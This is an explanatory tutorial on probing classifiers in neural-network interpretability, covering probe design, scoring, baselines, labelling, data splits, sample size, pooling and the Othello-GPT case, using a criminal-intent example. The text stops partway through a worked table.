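# How probing classifiers test whether a neural network has learned a skill

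## What a probe is and what a claim about a learned skill requires

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the length of a sentence, or whether a sentence in a court judgment describes the defendant's intent. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, researchers often conclude that the network has learned to recognise it.

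Probing is a method in interpretability research, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place its most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to find many kinds of information in model activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding it. The method remains in use. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities with language models, lists recent probing work on hallucinations, code and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Legal researchers used probing in a 2022 study of whether models that predict criminal charges identify the elements of a crime.

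### From text to vectors

A neural network does arithmetic, so text must first be converted into numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind all modern large language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token number. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of entries long.

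The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, a step called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into a token's vector, and another step transforms the result. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, the animal features may disappear as the vector moves through the blocks.

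Each block is a layer, and the vector it outputs for a token is the token's representation at that layer. Sentences and passages also have representations, such as the average of their tokens' vectors. Many early probing studies used recurrent networks, an older design that processes one word at a time and updates a single vector, the hidden state, after each one. In these networks, the hidden state is the representation.

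### Freezing the model and training the probe

A network's weights are the numbers that determine the arithmetic in every layer. Training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the desired ones, and freezing a model means no longer adjusting them. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained a translation system in the ordinary way and then froze its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They ran sentences through the encoder, collected a vector for each word, and trained a separate classifier to predict the word's grammatical tag from that vector. If the network's weights could still change, it would learn the property during the test, and the score would reflect what the network can be taught rather than what it had already learned.

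*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives a notation that distinguishes the two models and their two datasets. The right-hand column applies this notation to a legal case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| f | original model, which maps an input x to an output y | a network that predicts the charge from a description of the facts |
| D_O | original dataset, the pairs (x, y) that trained f | past cases with their charges |
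| f_l(x) | representation of x at layer l of f | the vector for one sentence at layer 6 |
| z | property of interest | whether the sentence describes intent |
| D_P | probing dataset, the pairs (x, z) | sentences that lawyers have labelled for intent |
| g | probe, which maps f_l(x) to z | a classifier that answers yes or no from the vector |

Belinkov writes the probe's score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) because it depends on the probe g, the model f, the model's training data D_O, and the labelled data D_P used for probing. A statement such as "layer 6 encodes intent with 90% accuracy" refers only to the model, but a different probe or a different set of labelled sentences could give a different accuracy for the same layer.

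The simplest common probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

g(h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the representation. For each possible label, the probe multiplies every number in h by a weight from W, adds up the products and adds a constant from b. The softmax function turns the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to one. With a vector of 1,000 numbers and two labels, the probe has 2,002 adjustable numbers, a tiny count beside the millions or billions in the network. Training sets them so as to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. In large language models, according to *LPASS*, researchers typically place one such probe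 after each layer.

### How to score a probe

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 sentences from judgments, of which 100 describe intent.

| | Sentence describes intent | Sentence does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers yes | 60 | 20 |
| Probe answers no | 40 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%, but a rule that always answers no would reach 90%. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of intent sentences that the probe finds, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.67 here. The rule that always answers no finds no intent sentences, so its recall and F1 are both zero.

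All these figures depend on a chosen cut-off, the probability above which the probe's output counts as a yes. AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms, does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test above contains 90,000 pairs of one intent sentence and one other sentence, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the probe ranks 81,000 of them correctly.

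The trouble with accuracy is a practical one. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained probes to predict yes-or-no facts about countries, such as membership of the World Bank. Always guessing the commoner answer gave an accuracy of 0.86, and the probes reached 0.90, which hardly looks worth the effort. The F-scores were 0.13 for guessing and 0.51 for the probes. (The guessing score is above zero presumably because "yes" is the commoner answer for a few of the facts.)

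### What the early studies hoped to learn

According to Belinkov, that study and Köhn (2015), *What's in an Embedding?*, are perhaps the first that fit the probing framework. Both worked with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Researchers at the time mostly tested embeddings on word similarity, and mostly in English. To study the structure of the vector space, Köhn trained linear classifiers in seven languages to predict a word's part of speech, gender, case, number or tense from its vector. A linear classifier divides the space into convex regions, one for each class, so high accuracy means that nouns, for example, lie together in a single region. Köhn compared the scores with a floor, set by always guessing the most common class, and an approximate ceiling, set by giving each word its own most frequent class. The ceiling was needed because "put",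 for example, has the same vector in the present and past tense. The better embeddings scored close to the ceiling.

Gupta and colleagues wanted to show that vectors built from patterns of word use also contain facts about the world. They paired the vectors of 260 countries with entries from the knowledge base Freebase, trained probes on some of the countries, and tested them on others. The probes predicted latitude and longitude best among the numerical facts, and also did well on income per head and fertility rates.

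A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight studied machine translation. Older translation systems had grammar built in, but neural systems learned from sentence pairs alone. The researchers asked, as Belinkov quotes them, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" In computer vision, Alain and Bengio wanted a diagnostic tool. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, and used probes to predict an image network's own output classes from each layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they measured.

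Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, wanted a finer measure of sentence vectors than their usefulness in a larger application. They tested whether the vectors encoded basic properties of a sentence, namely its length, the words it contains, and their order. Their stated premise was that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property from the vector, the vector did not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way.

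In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks on spelled-out sums such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))". One can solve this sum bracket by bracket, which gives −1 after the word "three", or keep a running total, which gives 6 at the same point. They trained "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden state of their best network. On sums with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy, though the fit was poor for sums whose brackets nest to the right. They wrote that high accuracy indicates that the information is "indeed computed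 by the network".

Over about two years, the conclusions researchers drew from probes grew from "these words cluster together" to "this is how the network solves the problem", although the probes themselves had barely changed.

### Four claims behind one score

Belinkov finds that researchers took good probe performance as a sign of several different things, often without defining them. To say that a network has learned a skill is to say a good deal. A skill, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to draw a stated distinction correctly on new inputs and to act on it in the model's own task. A high score supports that conclusion only if four separate claims are true:

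1. The information is in the representation, and the probe did not supply it.
2. Training put it there.
3. It is the skill, and not a surface feature that goes along with it.
4. The model uses it.

Testing them in this order makes sense because there is little point in asking how training produced an encoding that exists only in the probe, or whether a model uses a skill when the probe has found only a word that correlates with the label.

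Processing cannot add information about the input. Alain and Bengio state this as the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Whatever a layer contains about a sentence was therefore already in the sentence, and a powerful enough classifier could extract it from the raw text. The layers change how easy it is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of code. A person could recognise the lion quickly enough to escape only from the photograph. A claim that a property is decodable should therefore mean that a stated kind of probe predicts it from the representation better than a stated baseline does. Even then, the probe may have memorised its training examples or worked out the property by itself, so researchers also run control tasks with random labels.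 Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear probe because they wanted it to read out information, not perform complex computations of its own.

A good probe score does not show that training produced the encoding, because probes can also score well on networks that have learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. Passing the images through those random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Without this comparison, a 2% error on a trained network could be mistaken for evidence of learning. Many current models also go through more than one round of training, so researchers have to ask which round produced the encoding.

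Surface features are harder to rule out, since they can be anything that happens to vary with the label. Adi and colleagues gave their probe a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had it predict which word came first. One of their sentence vectors was a plain average of word vectors, which is the same whatever order the words come in. The probe was still right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they removed the sentence vector and kept just the two word vectors, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. Some words tend to come before others in English, and the probe had learned which. Its accuracy dropped to chance on sentences with shuffled words.

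Gupta and colleagues used probes to predict international calling codes from country vectors. The probes missed a country's true place in the ranking by about 12% of the list, compared with 27% for the baseline. They did well because calling codes are related to geography. Codes that start with 2 are mostly African, and those that start with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The probes did worse than the baseline on the ISO standard's numerical country codes, which follow a roughly alphabetical order. The vectors evidently contain a country's location, so the probes' success with calling codes doesn't show that the vectors contain knowledge of telephone numbers.

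A probe is least able to support the claim that the model uses the information. Researchers train f and g separately, and once they have extracted f_l(x), they no longer use the original task of predicting y. Belinkov notes that the result may indicate a correlation between representation and property, but it does not show that the property is involved in the model's predictions. Early work largely assumed this involvement. Testing it requires an intervention, such as erasing the property from the representation and checking whether the model's output changes.

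The claim of presence can hold while the others fail, as in this invented example. A network sorts case descriptions into theft, burglary and fraud. A researcher takes 2,000 sentences from the descriptions, labels each by whether it describes intent, which half do, and trains a linear probe on layer 6. The probe scores 95% on new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. Because the probe is small and the sentences are new, memorised examples cannot explain the result, so something in the layer's vectors separates the two groups.

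But nearly all the intent sentences contain "deliberately" or "intentionally", and hardly any of the others do. A probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, scores 94%, because even random weights assign different vectors to different words. The original probe answers no to "She had copied the key a week earlier" and yes to "He did not deliberately break the window". Its 95% accuracy is therefore a correct measure of how well it detects the two adverbs, not of how well it detects intent. Theft, burglary and fraud all require intent, so information about intent would not help the network choose between them. When the researcher removes every trace of the two words from the layer-6 vectors, the predicted charges do not change.

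## Turning a skill into labelled examples

The labelled sentences in the theft example were flawed before the researcher trained any probe, because two adverbs were enough to sort nearly all of them. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, so the groups should differ in the skill and in as little else as possible.

### Defining the property

"Understanding criminal intent" is too vague to label. Annotators need a rule that leads two people reading the same text to the same answer, such as "the sentence states or implies that the defendant meant to cause the result". Choosing this rule excludes recklessness, where someone knowingly takes a risk, even though recklessness is enough for some offences. Legal doctrine helps by dividing each crime into elements, and the dataset in the 2022 charge-prediction study was annotated for them.

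The researcher also has to choose whether to label words, sentences or passages. "She had copied the key a week earlier" implies intent only to a reader who knows that a burglary followed. If annotators read the whole case but the model processes each sentence alone, the label depends on information the model never received, so a low score isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill.

The negative examples need to be chosen as carefully as the positive ones. If the sentences without intent come mostly from passages about court procedure, the probe only has to tell events from procedure. Sentences about accidents, such as "He knocked the lamp over as he turned round", make better negatives. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tests probes for harmful replies mostly on pairs in which the same prompt has one harmful and one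 harmless reply. A probe that recognises only the topic scores at chance on such pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing without this kind of control. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a single feature of a language model's activations that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82.

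Finally, a model without the skill will still get some answers right, and the researcher should estimate how many. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor: the score that a stated set of simple inputs can already achieve. The ceiling is the score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's result then becomes

share of headroom recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

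If the floor is 0.80 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.90 is halfway between them, and one that scores 0.80 is no better than the floor. The floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher allows, so Garg recommends stating them before looking at the probe's score.

### Ten tasks for sentence vectors

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks that remain good examples to follow. Each task gives the classifier a single sentence vector as its only input. Adi and colleagues' earlier word-order task also supplied two word vectors, which turned out to account for most of the classifier's accuracy.

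| Task | What the probe predicts | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six length ranges the sentence falls in | 6 |
| Word content | which one of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains | 1,000 |
| Bigram shift | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 2 |
| Tree depth | how many levels the sentence's grammatical tree has | 8 |
| Top constituents | the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | 20 |
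| Tense | whether the main verb is present or past | 2 |
| Subject number | whether the main subject is singular or plural | 2 |
| Object number | whether the main object is singular or plural | 2 |
| Semantic odd man out | whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | 2 |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 2 |

All the sentences come from a collection of books and have between 5 and 28 words. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Every class has the same number of sentences, so a classifier that always gives the same answer does no better than chance. For tree depth, the researchers also sampled sentences to remove the natural correlation between depth and length.

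In the tense task, an automatic parser finds the main verb, and the verb's form determines the label. With a random split, "said" would appear in both the training and the test sentences, and a probe could memorise that "said" means past. Conneau and colleagues therefore let no main-verb form appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Other verbs can still give the answer away, because sentences tend to keep to one tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common one in the sentence. A classifier given only the words in a sentence, without their order, reaches 77.7% by using these other verbs. A probe should therefore beat 77.7%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, and even a high score may reflect knowledge of the sentence's general tense rather than an ability to find the main verb.

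The odd-man-out task tests whether a probe can tell if a sentence makes sense. The researchers replaced one noun or verb, producing sentences such as "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". A careless replacement would create rare word pairs, which a probe could detect without judging the sentence's meaning. So they chose replacements that form pairs with the neighbouring words about as common as the original pairs. They also never used both versions of a sentence, or the same replacement in more than one set. A classifier given word pairs scores below chance on this task. People score only 81.2%, partly because some altered sentences still make sense, such as "He pulled out the large round onion" (originally "cork").

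Both techniques would have helped the intent study. The researcher could have kept each intent word on one side of the train-test split and matched each intent sentence with one that uses the same word to deny intent.

### One network, two sets of labels

Research on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's result can depend on the labels. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

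In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network represents the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they had on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

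In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels. They marked each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the error at the best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
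|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | non-linear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | not tested | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose the network stores m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and t = 1 when black is to move and t = −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe would need a sum am + bt + c that is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The sums for the two black cases (m and t both 1, or both −1) add up to 2c, and so do the sums for the two white cases, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can meet this requirement, but a non-linear probe can in effect multiply m by t.

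The linear probe's 75% accuracy on the colour labels is also less impressive than it seems. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 75% of the time.

Garg's floor for this task is a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips. It gets 80% of squares right, more than the 74% of Garg's own linear probe on the colour labels. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The probe can therefore read the effect of the flips, which the list of moves does not give directly. Nanda and colleagues also changed the predicted moves by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations, so the new labels seem to match a format that the network uses.

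More recent work has changed the labels again. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, note that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which a collection of separate linear probes does not capture. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, label moves instead of squares. A move is either legal or breaks one of three rules: it lands on an occupied square, traps no opposing pieces, or is played out of turn. Linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three violations from each other.

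Cao and colleagues had good reason to want labels about rules. They cite evidence that a version of the network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Labels for squares cannot reveal that failure. But the new labels overlap. By the paper's definitions, every out-of-turn move also traps nothing, so it fits two of the classes, and annotators would need a rule for which label takes priority.

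### Agreement between annotators

A computer can work out the correct label for every Othello square, but labels for intent come from people, who disagree. Researchers usually check how much they disagree by having two annotators label the same examples independently.

| | Lawyer B: intent | Lawyer B: no intent |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: intent | 30 | 20 |
| Lawyer A: no intent | 10 | 140 |

These invented lawyers agree on 170 of 200 sentences, or 85%. Much of that could be chance, since both mostly answer no. Cohen's kappa, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, list among the measures of agreement between annotators, corrects for this:

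κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Lawyer A answers yes 25% of the time and lawyer B 20%. By chance they would both say yes in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases and both say no in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so E is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. If lawyer B had answered no to everything, the two would still have agreed on 75% of the sentences, but kappa would have been zero.

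Wrong labels limit what we can conclude from a probe's score. Conneau and colleagues used a parser to label sentences by tense, and when one of them checked 200 by hand, 85% of the labels were right. If that rate holds for the whole test set, a probe can score above 85% only by reproducing some of the parser's mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13%, so the models may have been wrong about some of the labels they disputed.

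High agreement does not make a label valid either. Two lawyers who both just look for "deliberately" will have a kappa close to 1.

### Splitting by document

Sentences from the same judgment share names, facts and the judge's phrasing. Suppose 60% of the sentences in a fraud judgment describe intent, but only 5% of those in a traffic judgment do. If the researcher splits the sentences at random, the probe can learn to recognise each judgment and predict its most common label. The researcher can prevent this by putting all the sentences from a judgment in either the training set or the test set.

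One dataset that Garg re-examined contains the release dates of songs, films and books. Its makers kept all works by the same creator together when they split the dataset into training and test data. Spelling patterns in the titles explained only 16% of the variation in dates, compared with 60% for the names of historical figures. Garg suggests that the split may explain the lower figure, since clues about one creator's titles don't help to date another's.

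Li and colleagues split their Othello data by position rather than by game. Successive positions differ by a single move, so near-copies could end up in both the training and test sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on whole held-out games, as did Garg, and both found that linear probes got about 25% of the colour labels wrong, compared with 20.4% in Li and colleagues' study. The split may account for part of that gap. It probably does not explain the non-linear probes' low error, which was no higher in Nanda and colleagues' comparison.

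### Rare classes

In real judgments, one sentence in ten or fewer may be about intent. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that when positives are very scarce, discarding negatives to balance the classes wastes useful data. Its probes were trained to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positives, keeping all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

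Another common remedy is to give each rare example more weight in training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this in four comparisons on two datasets of harmful content. Weighting raised AUC by 0.4 points in one comparison and lowered it by up to 2.1 points in the other three.

The mix of classes in the test set affects a probe's precision, but not its recall or AUC. The probe in the earlier scoring example found 60 of 100 intent sentences and raised 20 false alarms among 900 others, for a precision of 75%. On a balanced test set with 100 of each, the same probe would raise about two false alarms, and its precision would be 96%. A balanced test set is fine for comparing probes, but precision measured on it is a poor guide to how a probe would perform on whole judgments.

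### How many examples a probe needs

Probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Zhu and colleagues propose calculating the size from a result in learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the trained probe's accuracy is within ε of the best that any probe of its kind could achieve, where

ε = √(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of different probes that the training could produce. Solving for n gives

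n = 2 ln(2|F| / δ) / ε².

In their worked case, the vectors have 4,096 numbers, δ is 10⁻⁸ and ε is 0.05. The probe has 4,097 weights, each stored as one of 2³² possible values, and they set |F| to 2³² × 4,097. The logarithm is then 49.6, so n is 2 × 49.6 / 0.0025, or about 40,000 examples.

This count of possible probes is far too low because it multiplies 2³² by 4,097. If each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values independently, the number of combinations is 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With the correct count, the formula requires about 73 million examples, which is more than anyone will label, so it doesn't guarantee that 40,000 are enough.

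The formula may still be useful as a rule of thumb, because Zhu and colleagues also tested their recommendations by simulation. To compare two models, they run a small pilot, measure the difference in accuracy and set ε to half of it. Halving the difference quadruples the number of examples the formula gives. In one case, they compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The pilot difference was 0.13, for which the formula gave 22,263 training examples. In the simulations, 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to detect the difference at least 80% of the time, the usual standard for such tests.

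Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needs by training probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes that detect high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, and most probes that detect harmful replies stopped improving at 110 to 350. Probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

The difference came mostly from variety across kinds of conversation. Within a single kind, around 7 to 11 examples were typically enough for half the possible gain, whatever the property. But when a probe trained on one kind of conversation was tested on the others, it scored an AUC of 0.98 for high stakes and 0.80 for instruction-following. So a researcher who has labelled intent in fraud cases should test the probe on assault cases before labelling more fraud cases.

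### Properties that nobody labelled

A probe can only find a property that someone thought to label. Belinkov points out that this limits research to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English, and to properties that researchers already expect to matter. A charge-prediction network might sort cases by the value of the stolen goods, for example, and a probe for intent would not reveal this.

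Belinkov mentions a 2020 attempt by Michael, Botha and Tenney to loosen this limit. Their method learns groupings that help to predict a known property. Some of these groupings matched familiar categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were categories that the usual datasets do not label. The method still needs a known property to start from. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues had the correct colour of every square after every move, but nobody found the linear code until someone tried the label "mine".

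## Extracting the representations and fitting the probe

Once the examples have labels, a short program can extract the representations and fit the probe. The steps below assume that the researcher has already split the documents into training, validation and test sets.

1. Run the frozen model. Pass each text through it once, using the model's own tokenizer.
2. Store the activations. Save the vector for each token at each layer, along with the example's label.
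3. Choose the layers and token positions to try. Every layer and the last token of each text are a reasonable start.
4. Pool over tokens. If an example covers several tokens, combine their vectors into one.
5. Standardise. For each number in the vector, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Compute both from the training set, and apply them to all three sets.
6. Fit a probe on the training set for each combination of layer, position and settings.
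7. Tune on the validation set. Score every probe there and keep the best.
8. Test once. Run that single probe on the test set and report its score next to the baselines.

Storage is the main practical constraint. With 2,000 sentences of 30 tokens, 33 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per vector, step 2 produces about 16 gigabytes of data. Pooling each sentence's token vectors into one vector per layer while the model runs reduces this to about half a gigabyte.

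Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used nearly this procedure to predict whether a language model would solve a maths problem, from activations recorded before it began to answer. They set aside 20% of the training problems for validation and tried every layer, several token positions and eight probe settings. For a model with 28 layers and five positions, that makes 1,120 linear probes. They used the test set only for the probe with the best validation score.

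### Where to read the model

Each block of a transformer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid).

A probe can be trained on the attention output, the feed-forward output or the residual stream. Most researchers use the residual stream because it combines the outputs of all earlier blocks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 60 to 90% from the residual stream and 20 to 40% from the attention outputs.

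The choice of token matters too. In most current language models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "He broke the window, but only by accident", the vector at "window" can't reflect the words "by accident", so a probe for intent should read the end of the sentence. For a similar reason, Li and Subramani use the last piece when a tokenizer splits a word. A common bug is to read the last position in a batch, which is padding for shorter texts.

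In BERT, each token's vector depends on the text both before and after it. BERT also adds a special classification token to the start of each input, and its designers trained that token's vector to predict whether one sentence follows another. Many researchers use this vector as a summary of the sentence, though that training doesn't guarantee that it contains information about the property they want to test.

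### One vector from many tokens

| Pooling method | Vector for a text with token vectors x₁ to x_N | When it may help |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | x_N | the model reads left to right |
| Classification token | the vector of the special token | the model is BERT or similar |
| Mean | (x₁ + … + x_N) / N | the whole text expresses the property |
| Max | the largest value of each number across all tokens | a few tokens carry a strong signal |
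| Attention | a₁x₁ + … + a_Nx_N, with weights a learned along with the probe | the relevant words can be anywhere |

Averaging vectors across tokens can dilute a signal that appears at only one token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines pairs of prompts that are identical except for a final "Yes" or "No". In a model that reads left to right, all the earlier vectors in a pair are the same. The paper points out that the difference between the two averages is therefore the difference at the last token divided by the number of tokens, which was nearly 200 for a set of film reviews.

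Averaging also discards word order, which can hurt or help. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also compared paraphrases, which share a meaning but differ in form. Averaging the token vectors, instead of placing them end to end, made the grammatical matches look less similar at every layer and the paraphrases more similar. Using only the last token had both effects, but more weakly.

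No pooling method is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested three methods on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records. Using the last token worked best for the environmental sentences, and max pooling worked best for the social and governance ones. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 strategies, including averages over only the named entities or only the subject, verb and object. It makes sense to tune the pooling method on the validation set, like any other setting.

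Researchers should use the same method of selecting or pooling tokens when they fit a probe and when they apply it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score (max pooling). The AUC fell in every case. This is only weak evidence against max pooling itself, because no probe in that comparison had been fitted to all the tokens.

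For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores:

w · (x₁ + … + x_N)/N + b = [(w · x₁ + b) + … + (w · x_N + b)] / N.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the token-by-token version because it also produces a heat map of which words raised the score. For the intent probe, this map would have immediately shown that the two adverbs were raising the score.

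### Three kinds of probe

Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, it computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

This is the softmax probe from earlier, reduced to two labels, where x is the representation and p the probability of a yes. Training chooses w and b to minimise

J = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the sum runs over the n training examples. The first part is cross-entropy. The last term, the L2 penalty, is λ times the sum of the squared weights. It matters because representations are so long. With 4,096 numbers per vector and no more than 4,097 training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin. The penalty favours small weights and so discourages the probe from relying on accidents of the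 training set. The researcher sets its strength, λ, on the validation data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10,000.

The penalty is also the reason for standardising. A number that varies by hundredths needs a much larger weight to influence the score than one that varies by thousands, so it incurs a larger penalty. Li and Subramani found activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Without standardising, the same λ would have quite different effects in the two models.

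The difference-of-means probe needs no such training. It averages the vectors of the positive examples to get μ₁ and those of the negative examples to get μ₀, and computes

θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The probe outputs yes when θ · x is greater than θ · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2, the score of the midpoint between the two averages. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this rule. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses a threshold of zero instead. The two rules agree if the midpoint lies at zero, as it does after standardising when the classes are the same size.

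A non-linear probe usually has one hidden layer:

p = σ(v · ReLU(Ux + a) + c).

The matrix U and the vector a produce a set of intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and v and c combine the results into a score. This probe can respond to combinations, such as the product that gave a disc's colour in the Othello example. It also has far more adjustable numbers. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, logistic regression has 4,097, while a network with 256 hidden units, the size that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, has about 1.05 million.

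### Six points by hand

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Longer sentences raise both by the same amount, and intent adds 2 to x₁. The researcher has six training sentences, three with intent and three without, and the two groups have matching lengths.

| Sentence | x₁ | x₂ | Intent | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | yes | −2 | 0.88 |
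| B | 4 | 2 | yes | 2 | 0.91 |
| C | 6 | 4 | yes | 6 | 0.94 |
| D | 0 | 0 | no | −6 | 0.06 |
| E | 2 | 2 | no | −2 | 0.09 |
| F | 4 | 4 | no | 2 | 0.12 |

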